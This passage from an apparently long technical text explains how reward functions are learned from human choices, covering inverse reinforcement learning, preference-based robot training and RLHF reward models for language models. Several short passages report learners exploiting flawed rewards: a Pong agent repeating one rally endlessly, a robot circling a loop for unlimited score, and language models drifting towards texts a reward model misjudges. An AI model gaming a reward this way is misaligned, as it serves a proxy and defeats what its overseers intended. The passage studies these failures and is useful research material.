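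For the softmax rule with a weighted sum of features, the curvature is the variance of the features across the menu. If the likely routes on a menu are similar, c is small and the guarantee is weak. The condition must also hold for the person's true rule, which is unknown, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. The bound is very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 50, which would allow the model to underrate the person's actions by a factor of e⁵⁰.

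The experiments are therefore more informative about ordinary cases. In small grid worlds with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further off, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the role of chance. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence.

They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position from the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate them. As the learner's model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This was a favourable test, because the learner had only one number to infer and its model moved in a straight line towards the correct one. In practice,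 an improvement to a model may correct one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting.

Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems do not have, and that a small error in the parameters can still reverse the order of policies. Both objections are sound and consistent with the experiments. The theory rules out a general guarantee of a good result, but several plausible biases still did limited damage in the simple tasks tested.

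Other simulations suggest that the wrong assumption does more harm than the bias. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that irrational behaviour sometimes helped a learner that had a correct model of the irrationality. Assuming softmax choices instead reduced the learner's accuracy by far more than accuracy varied between types of irrationality. In one of their examples, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is further away than that, and the softmax learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

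Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both the choice rule and the reward from a single dataset just by preferring simple explanations. Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends estimating the whole set of utility functions that fit the observed choices and using that set for predictions. This needs no assumption about noise, but it assumes that the person maximises some utility function within a known budget, and the set may be too large to determine what a system should do. A learner can also ask people to compare two trajectories directly, so that the options they chose between are known.

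## Robot motions: learning a reward from comparisons

A person can compare motions that a robot has made without being able to perform the task. For example, nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged robot, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

### Two clips at a time

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this work for neural networks. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. One network assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total reward R is the sum of these rewards. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two totals into a choice probability, and training adjusts the network to make the person's answers more probable. A second network controls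 the robot and learns to maximise the predicted reward, and the robot's movements provide new clips to compare.

People sometimes press the wrong button, however large the difference between the clips. The likelihood therefore assumes that one answer in ten is random:

P(1 over 2) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If the predicted gap is 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the plain Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The allowance raises this to 1 in 20, so one mistake no longer outweighs dozens of careful answers.

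In eight simulated robot tasks, an artificial judge compared pairs of clips and always preferred the one with more true reward. After 700 of these answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward itself. Answers from human contractors ranged from half as useful to just as useful as the judge's, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

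The team also collected 5,500 human answers for each of seven Atari games. In most of the games, training on these answers worked about as well as training on the artificial judge's answers, or slightly worse. The program trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard program trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. The backflip had no true reward to compare with. The robot learned it from 900 answers, which one of the researchers gave in less than an hour.

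The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the reward network was not trained on the later behaviour and captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Later work has continued to use this procedure. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same likelihood. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGPT among the language models fine-tuned with rewards learned this way.

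### Carrying knowledge from one motion to another

Hundreds of answers are too many to ask of someone teaching a household robot a preference. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) asked for only fifteen in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Their robot arm plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and the reward of a shot depends on its speed and angle in a way only the person knows.

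Learning from so few answers requires assuming that similar shots have similar rewards. A Gaussian process models the rewards of any set of shots as jointly Gaussian, and it can express this assumption with a covariance between rewards that falls as the shots become less alike. In the simplest version, the covariance between the rewards of two shots is e^(−θd²), where d is the distance between the shots' features and θ controls how quickly the covariance falls with distance.

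Suppose the robot's model gives every shot's reward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the robot then learns that one shot has a reward of 1. For a neighbouring shot with a correlation of 0.8, the expected reward rises to 0.8 and the variance falls to 0.36. For a distant shot with a correlation of 0.1, the expected reward rises only to 0.1 and the variance falls only to 0.99.

The uncertain weights in the drivers' routes example also defined a Gaussian process, but it allowed only linear reward functions. A linear function of speed and angle has its maximum at an edge of the permitted range, so it can be highest for the hardest or the leftmost shot but never for a moderate one. With the covariance e^(−θd²), the reward function can peak anywhere.

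Benavoli and Azzimonti use a simulated person, Alice, to show how comparisons between some options can reveal preferences between others. Alice compares pairs of room temperatures. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, the model could not determine whether she preferred 18 or 20 degrees. After 40 comparisons, it predicted with near certainty that she preferred 20, although she had never compared the two.

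### The likelihood of a pick

The learner never observes a reward, only picks. Write f(A) for the unknown reward of motion A, and suppose the person judges it with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Thurstone's Case V, with an unknown function in place of a list of separate means, then gives

P(A over B, given f) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2·σ) ).

Benavoli and Azzimonti credit Chu and Ghahramani with first combining a likelihood of this kind with a Gaussian process, in 2005.

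With k motions on the menu, the noise of the chosen motion enters every comparison with a rival. If v is that noise in units of σ, the integral for independent utilities becomes

P(i, given f) = ∫ φ(v) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ Φ( v + (f(i) − f(j))/σ ) dv.

Because f is fixed but unknown, the picks are independent only once f is given, so the learner averages over f once, for all the picks together:

P(all picks) = ∫ ∏ₜ P(pick t, given f) · p(f) df.

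Suppose the learner's belief about the gap f(A) − f(B) has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise in each comparison also has variance 1, and the person picks A ten times in a row. Averaging over f separately for each pick gives each a probability of 1/2, or 1/1,024 for all ten. The correct probability for all ten is 1/11, because A wins every time only if the gap exceeds all ten independent noise terms, and each of these eleven identically distributed numbers is equally likely to be the largest. A learner that averages pick by pick would also give A a probability of 1/2 in the eleventh comparison, as if it had learned nothing from the first ten, when the correct probability is 11/12.

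Noise may also persist across comparisons. If an awkward camera angle makes one motion look bad, it will look bad in every comparison that uses the same recording. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated such errors by giving each temperature a single error that affected all its comparisons. With 80 comparisons, a model that assumed independent noise in each comparison fitted the errors as real preferences, and its estimates were far too confident. Adding an unknown error term for each temperature and inferring it along with the utility corrected this.

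### A belief that leans to one side

If the belief about the reward is Gaussian, updating it on a direct but noisy measurement of the reward gives another Gaussian. Updating on a pick instead multiplies the belief by a curve that rises from 0 to 1, which removes much of one side and leaves the other nearly unchanged. The resulting belief is lopsided, so it is no longer exactly Gaussian.

Two common methods replace the lopsided belief with a Gaussian one. Laplace's method centres the Gaussian on the belief's peak and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation goes through the picks one at a time and adjusts a Gaussian stand-in for each to match the belief's mean and variance. The table shows the learner's belief about the gap between A and B after one pick of A, with variances of 1 as before.

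| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.750 |
| Laplace | 0.506 | 0.813 | 0.733 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.753 |

Expectation propagation matches the mean and variance exactly here only because there is a single pick. With several picks it is also approximate, though Bıyık and colleagues describe it as more accurate than Laplace's method. They chose Laplace's method because it is faster, which matters when a person is waiting for the next question.

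The exact belief also has a known form, called a skew-Gaussian distribution, from which a program can draw samples. The method relies on the fact that a pick is a set of linear inequalities. If the person chose motion i, then its reward plus noise exceeds the reward plus noise of every rival on the menu. Benavoli and Azzimonti sample as follows:

1. Start from any set of rewards and noise terms that satisfies all the inequalities.
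2. Draw a second set from the original Gaussian distribution, ignoring the picks. Together the two sets define an ellipse.
3. Calculate which parts of the ellipse satisfy all the inequalities.
4. Choose a random point on those parts as the new set, and repeat from step 2.

Every point chosen this way is valid. A program that drew from the original distribution and discarded the draws that contradicted the picks would keep only about one in 500,000 after 19 unrelated comparisons. The same steps work for picks from longer menus, which only add inequalities. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a logistic likelihood allows no comparable exact expression, and they use an approximation for their softmax model of rankings. The softmax rule therefore loses much of its usual computational advantage when the beliefs about the reward are Gaussian.

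The standard Gaussian process calculation takes time proportional to N³, where N is the number of training points. That time is negligible for fifteen answers but not for the thousands that a reward network needs.

### Which motions to show next

With only fifteen questions, the robot has to choose them well. Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair of motions whose comparison has the highest expected information, measured in bits. This is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward function:

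information = h(P(A over B)) − average over f of h(P(A over B, given f)),

where h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). The first term favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict, and the second penalises questions that the person would answer almost at random. In the following examples the noise in a comparison again has variance 1.

| Pair of motions | Expected gap | Variance of the belief about the gap | Information in bits |
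|---|---|---|---|
| The same motion twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately uncertain | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Very uncertain | 0 | 4 | 0.54 |
| One clear favourite | 3 | 1 | 0.04 |

The learner cannot predict the answer in any of the first three rows, but in the first row the answer is pure noise. If the learner chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were, it might keep asking that one forever.

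Bıyık and colleagues replace the average in the second term with a quick formula, but the printed version uses half the noise variance that their choice model implies. It gives 0.41 bits for the second row instead of 0.28. It also gives 0.23 bits to a pair whose gap is already known to be exactly 1, although the answer would provide no information. If the program contains the same error, it chose worse questions than the method allows, and the experiments may understate how well the method works.

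Christiano and colleagues had used a cruder rule. They trained several reward networks on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than asking about random pairs.

### Fifteen questions about golf

Bıyık and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people in two tasks. In one, a car responds to another car cutting in front of it, and in the other, a robot knocks a falling capsule towards baskets. The Gaussian process learned the reward better than a linear model when the true reward was a quadratic function of the features. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, as expected, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing questions by expected information also worked better than choosing them at random. They repeated each simulation only five times.

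In the golf study, ten people each gave every one of the eight targets a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. Each person answered fifteen questions for each of three learners, plus five random questions that were used to test the learners' predictions. Finally, each learner played the shot it predicted to be best, and the person rated that shot from 1 to 9.

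| Reward model and questions | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the first learner were statistically significant. However, the accuracies are based on only 50 test answers in total, so a difference of 12 percentage points is six answers. The ratings are more persuasive because they measure whether the robot did what the person wanted.

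The linear model's poor rating is weak evidence about linear models in general, because the team designed a task in which such a model cannot give the highest reward to a target in the middle. The comparison between chosen and random questions is fairer because both learners had the same reward model and the same number of answers. Choosing the questions raised the average rating from 5.1 to 6.9.

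### More motions, and demonstrations as well

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) extends this work to choices of the best of several motions, full rankings, and comparisons on a scale. Longer menus can yield more information per answer, but the best question is harder to find. A thousand recorded motions form about half a million pairs but 41 billion menus of four, so a program can score every pair but only a small sample of the menus.

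The same thesis combines comparisons with demonstrations. People often demonstrate robot motions poorly because an arm with many joints is hard to steer, but even a clumsy demonstration can rule out many reward functions before the first comparison question. The two kinds of evidence are independent given the reward function, so their likelihoods multiply.

This works only if the learner assigns each kind of evidence its own noise level. Someone using an unfamiliar joystick may stray far from the intended path and still compare two recordings reliably. A learner that assumed the same noise for both would give the joystick data too much weight or the comparisons too little.

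### Do people add up rewards?

Christiano and colleagues set the utility of a clip equal to the total reward collected during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people judge clips differently. In its example, a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

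Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done. Let V(s) be the highest total reward still obtainable from situation s. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

If both clips start five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference into the logistic formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.982.

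This is still a random utility model, with negative regret as the mean utility. Knox and colleagues also define a version for uncertain outcomes that scores each action by its average result. Under that version, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

They prove that, with unlimited data, preferences based on regret determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while preferences based on summed reward may not. Suppose a gamble wins r points or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe alternative gives 0. The gamble is worth taking if r is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who always prefers the larger summed reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices whether r is 11 or 9.

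In theory, noise in the answers removes this obstacle, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person would mistakenly prefer safety to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if r is 9 and once in 60,000 if r is 11. In practice, nobody could collect enough answers to tell these rates apart, and random button presses would hide the difference anyway.

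Noise does not help detect a constant added to the reward of every step, because the constant changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and so doesn't affect preferences between them. But the constant can change the robot's best plan. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a robot that earns a point per step instead of losing one does best to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed all variable-length episodes, although they said they did so because the end of an episode would reveal information about the task.

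Knox and colleagues tested the theory on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom they trained on a delivery game. The vehicle moves across a grid and gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and loses a small amount for each step, depending on the road surface. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour.

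This is good evidence for a game in which a trained player can see the best move. The model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less true of people with less expertise. Someone who watches a robot arm for two seconds may have little idea how it should best continue. Regret is also harder to compute, because the learner must find the best behaviour under every reward function it considers, so the experiments used an approximation.

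The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues offers an explanation for why methods based on summed reward succeed if people do in fact judge by regret. A learner that wrongly assumes people judge by summed reward will give each step a score equal to minus its regret. In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. In every situation the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so a robot that maximises the total of these scores still behaves optimally. It may also learn faster, because each score shows at once whether the action was right.

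The explanation depends on the scores being accurate. If estimation error makes the scores around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, the robot can collect unlimited reward by going round it and will never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend taking the highest-scoring action in each situation, with no further training.

Some of the 2017 results fit this account. The people who judged Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking, before the player scored any points. But the artificial judge added up true rewards exactly, and simulated robots trained on 1,400 of its answers also did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. A learned reward can therefore be easier to learn from than the true one even when nobody judges by regret.

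The dispute matters most for short clips cut from the middle of longer behaviour. When two motions start in the same situation, have deterministic outcomes and run until the task is over, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is 0, so regret and summed reward predict the same choices. Golf shots come close to this case. Bıyık and colleagues also give each whole shot a single reward, so their model doesn't assume that people add up rewards within a shot.

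### Gaussian or softmax noise?

None of these experiments shows whether Gaussian or Gumbel noise describes people better. Christiano and colleagues used the logistic curve throughout, and Bıyık and colleagues used the normal curve for all three of their golf learners. Knox and colleagues compared two definitions of utility on the same human answers, but used the logistic curve for both.

Comparisons between two motions are a poor way to settle the question, because the two curves are nearly identical after rescaling. They differ mainly in how often a much weaker motion wins, and if one answer in ten is random, it wins about once in 20 under both. A useful test would be to have people choose from three or more motions, some of them similar, and fit both likelihoods to the same answers. The Gaussian model would then need correlated noise as well as correlated beliefs about the reward. With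 independent noise, it would treat two nearly identical motions much as the softmax rule treats the two buses.

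## Ranking language-model answers

A language model learns to continue documents by predicting which words come next in large amounts of text, but this is not the same as answering questions well. To improve the answers, developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to people's preferences and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), follows the procedure Christiano and colleagues used for robots, with answers in place of clips.

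### How InstructGPT used rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts (questions or instructions), and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
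3. For 31,000 prompts, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

Each ranking covered four to nine answers. The training loss splits a ranking of K answers into all its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and averages over them:

loss = −(average over pairs) ln σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ),

where r is the score, x is the prompt, y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model, with the score as the mean utility. Taking the average gives a ranking of nine answers the same weight as a ranking of four, although it contains more information.

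Ouyang and colleagues put all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step. When they instead shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same answer eight times. Keeping the pairs together also saves computation, because the model processes each answer only once.

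The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

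### From scores to a new language model

A language model trained only to maximise the score may drift towards strange texts that the reward model scores wrongly. The usual training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the solution, which in simplified notation is

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(r(y)/β),

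where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second has a reward higher by 1. If β is 0.5, the odds in favour of the second answer rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² = 1.85, and its probability rises to 0.65.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the reward. It replaces each reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original probability. The language model can then learn from the preferences without a separate reward model. The replacement leaves out an unknown constant, but the constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards.

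For the same reason, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, proves. An answer that scores 3 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

### What developers collect now

The standard format in recent publications is a pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the "canonical implementation" and fits it to such pairs by maximum likelihood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also describes a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, which developers can refine with new feedback as the language model improves. Besides ordinary annotators, *From Approximation to Emergence* lists experts, other AI systems and automatic checks of whether a task succeeded as sources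 of labels.

Public datasets follow the same format. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 130,000 training samples, drawn mainly from two collections of pairs, Skywork Reward Preference 80K and a version of UltraFeedback converted to pairs. The original *UltraFeedback* (2023) has numerical scores from an AI system, and its reward model uses them to set a margin m between 0 and 1 by which the better answer should win:

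loss = −ln σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − m ).

With a margin m, σ no longer gives a choice probability. If the rewards are equal and m is 1, the formula gives 0.27 for each of the two possible preferences, and these do not add up to one.

People sometimes choose among more than two answers. Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one of them and so makes a choice among k answers without extra work. *Beyond Pairwise* trains language models from ranked choices. But the textbooks and large public datasets described here use pairs, though AI companies may collect other data that they do not publish.

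Reward-model data is also sparse, since an answer usually appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. There, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each. No method could estimate a separate utility for each answer from reward-model data, so the network has to predict utility from features of the text.

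### When a longer menu reverses the preference

Xu and colleagues show that having people choose from longer menus of answers, instead of pairs, can make a learner favour the answers that most people like less. In their simulation, 60 per cent of people like one kind of answer, 40 per cent like another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. The original model, which writes the answers people choose from, already produces the majority's kind 80 per cent of the time. When people choose between two answers, both RLHF with a reward model and DPO learn, given enough data, to produce the majority's kind almost always, but with longer menus they learn to produce the minority's kind almost always.

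This happens for the same reason that the planner misjudged the buses. Suppose a menu has two answers of the majority's kind, A₁ and A₂, and one of the minority's kind, B. The majority splits its choices between A₁ and A₂, so people pick A₁, A₂ and B with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A softmax learner then assigns B a reward ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than that of A₁ or A₂. If the menu had only A₁ and B, people would pick A₁ 60 per cent of the time, and the learner would correctly assign A₁ a reward 0.41 higher than B's.

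Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, the reversal happens with unlimited data when the majority's share of the population is smaller than the average share of answers of its preferred kind on menus that contain both kinds. A mixed pair has one answer of each kind, so that average share is 50 per cent and the majority prevails. In the simulation, the average share is 60 per cent for menus of three, 66 for four and 70 for five. A majority of 60 per cent is therefore exactly on the borderline with three answers and loses with four or more.

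Under this condition, the reversal becomes more likely the more often the original model writes what most people want, because more near-duplicates of those answers then appear on the menus. If the model wrote both kinds of answer equally often, the share would stay at one half and longer menus would do no harm, as in Yellott's example with the drinks.

The reversal is complete in the simulation only because the penalty for moving away from the original model becomes negligible as the data grow. With a fixed β of 1 and a false reward gap of 0.29, the learner would still move in the wrong direction, but the odds in favour of the majority's kind would fall only from 4:1 to 3:1.

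Xu and colleagues also trained a real reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4's were more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was told to prefer a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, however many of the options came from GPT-4.

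One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 menus of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70 per cent of the choices, which is roughly the best possible when the choices are this random. The one trained on menus predicted fewer than half.

The softmax rule accounts for this result. In the menus of four, the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 per cent of the picks and each GPT-4 answer gets 23 per cent. A softmax learner infers that GPT-3.5 would win 56 per cent of pairs, although the true figure is about 30. (The paper works through a similar example but reverses the direction of the inference.)

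This demonstrates the mechanism convincingly, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers chose the three-to-one ratio themselves, presented results for a single prompt and used no human annotators. Menus written by one language model could well be just as unbalanced, because it often produces several versions of the same answer.

Two other training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and it treats the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer as that answer's reward. If 60 per cent of people prefer any answer of the majority's kind to any of the minority's, the model learns to make each majority answer 1.5 times as probable as each minority answer. With ten possible answers of each kind, the majority's kind gets 60 per cent of the total, as intended. With ten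 majority answers and a hundred minority answers, it gets 15/(15 + 100), or 13 per cent. A related method called SLiC has the same problem. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, but they did not test this on real language models.

### Which formats are safe

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert each choice from a long menu into several pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. In their example, the conversion does not help if people pick only their favourite. The table shows the odds in favour of A₁ over B that different learners would infer from unlimited data about the menu of A₁, A₂ and B. The correct odds are 1.5.

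| Data | Likelihood | Inferred odds |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers | Bradley-Terry | 1.50 |
| Picks from all three | Softmax | 0.75 |
| Picks from all three, split into pairs | Bradley-Terry | 0.75 |
| Full rankings | Plackett-Luce | 2.00 |
| Full rankings, split into pairs | Bradley-Terry | 1.50 |

Splitting the picks into pairs fails because people who pick A₂ also prefer A₁ to B, but their picks don't record this preference. Full rankings, the format OpenAI used for InstructGPT, do record it and so avoid the reversal. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives exactly the right odds. The Plackett-Luce model puts the answers in the right order but overestimates the gap between them.

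As with the buses, independent Gaussian noise of equal variance would lead to the same mistake, and letting the utilities of A₁ and A₂ be correlated would fix it.

### Two properties with the same name

A learner trained on pairs can still be affected by a third option in some ways. So far, IIA has meant Luce's property, that the odds between two options are the same on every menu. Voting theorists use the same name for the property that a group's choice between two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, test RLHF for the voting property.

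In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two of five people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins by three votes to two. If the group also compares both with green, red has seven pairwise wins, blue has six and green has two. The Borda count, an election rule, ranks options by these totals, so it chooses red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showing that rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry model rank options in the same order as the Borda count.

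Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of all three comparisons puts red's reward 0.31 above blue's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, although only 40 per cent do. Like every softmax model, it satisfies Luce's property, but it violates the voting property because it gives each colour a single reward, which must also fit the comparisons with green. Red's reward ends up above blue's because red beats green every time, while blue beats green only three times in five.

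Luce's property concerns how choices change when the menu changes but the scores stay fixed, while the voting property concerns how the scores change when a third option enters the data but the group's opinions of the first two stay the same. If the group's choices followed a Bradley-Terry model, both properties would hold, because the comparisons with green would agree with the direct comparison of red and blue.

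Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour. They used 2,048 artificial comparisons for each test. After standard RLHF, the model nearly always answered blue when the data covered two colours and red when the data covered three.

They recommend a different voting rule, the maximal lottery. It picks an option at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities beats, on average, in head-to-head votes. If one option beats every other by a majority, the rule always chooses it. A second copy of Gemma, trained with an algorithm that approximates this rule, answered blue in both tests. When the group's preferences formed a cycle (red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red), this copy gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

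The experiment shows that green affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that blue is the right answer. Two of the five people put blue last, and nobody puts red last. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it counterintuitive to choose red when a majority puts blue first. Someone who wants an answer that everybody can accept might still choose red. The rankings also don't show how strongly the two people dislike blue.

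### A distribution of scores for each answer

The standard reward model gives each answer one score and assumes the same noise for all of them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead gives each answer a probability distribution over whole-number scores from 1 to 9. A language model reads the answer, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next symbol, rescaled to add up to one, form the distribution. The two scores in a pair are independent, so the likelihood of a preference is

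P(A over B) = Σₛ P(S_A = s) · P(S_B < s).

This is a random utility model in which the noise can have a different shape for every answer. The average score serves as the reward. The data consist of pairs, as in the usual method.

The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models. But the models compared differ in size and training data, and the smallest gain is over GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Training the same language model with each likelihood gives a better comparison. In that test, replacing the new likelihood with Bradley-Terry lowered performance by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent.

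A test on role-playing conversations gave similar results. Each of its 500 questions has 5 to 10 answers, and the overall score combines accuracy on pairs with success at finding good and bad answers. The last column adds a method that uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to move scores into the matching third of the scale.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with margin | Ordinal | Ordinal with quality labels |
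|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play only | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Role play and general | 66.3 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.2 |

Without the quality labels, the new likelihood is only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than Bradley-Terry with a margin. The labels improve the results more than the new likelihood does. They also give the scores an absolute meaning that pairs cannot provide, so a developer could reject every answer below a chosen score.

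The likelihood also mishandles ties. If two answers have the same uniform distribution over the nine scores, each wins with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 1/9, but a tie counts for neither. Training therefore pushes the distributions apart even when people find the answers equally good.

The paper presents the spread of a score distribution as a measure of the model's confidence and of disagreement between annotators. Pairwise choices are weak evidence for either. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. The model can fit this by giving B a fixed score of 5 and giving A a 60 per cent chance of scoring 9 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring 1. It can fit the same data equally well by fixing A's score at 5 and giving B a 60 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring 9. The choices therefore don't determine which answer people disagree about.

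A calibration test compared the model's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 10.6 per cent for the new model and 5.2 per cent with quality labels, compared with 26.7 per cent for the Qwen model it is built on. The test did not include a Bradley-Terry reward model, so it can't show that the distributions caused the improvement.

The flexible distributions might help with picks from longer menus, though the paper does not train on any. The model could fit the menu of A₁, A₂ and B by giving B a very high score with probability 0.4 and a very low one otherwise, with A₁ and A₂ always in between. It would then predict both that B gets 40 per cent of picks from the menu and that it loses 60 per cent of the time in pairs. But, as with the erratic restaurant, it would attribute these results to disagreement about B, when they really come from the similarity between A₁ and A₂.

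Under the Gaussian version that Menet and colleagues suggested, it would also be hard to tell from pairs which answer the disagreement concerns. QRM, URM and PURM, which the ordinal paper cites, also attach a distribution or a measure of uncertainty to the reward.

### A probit model for choosing a language model

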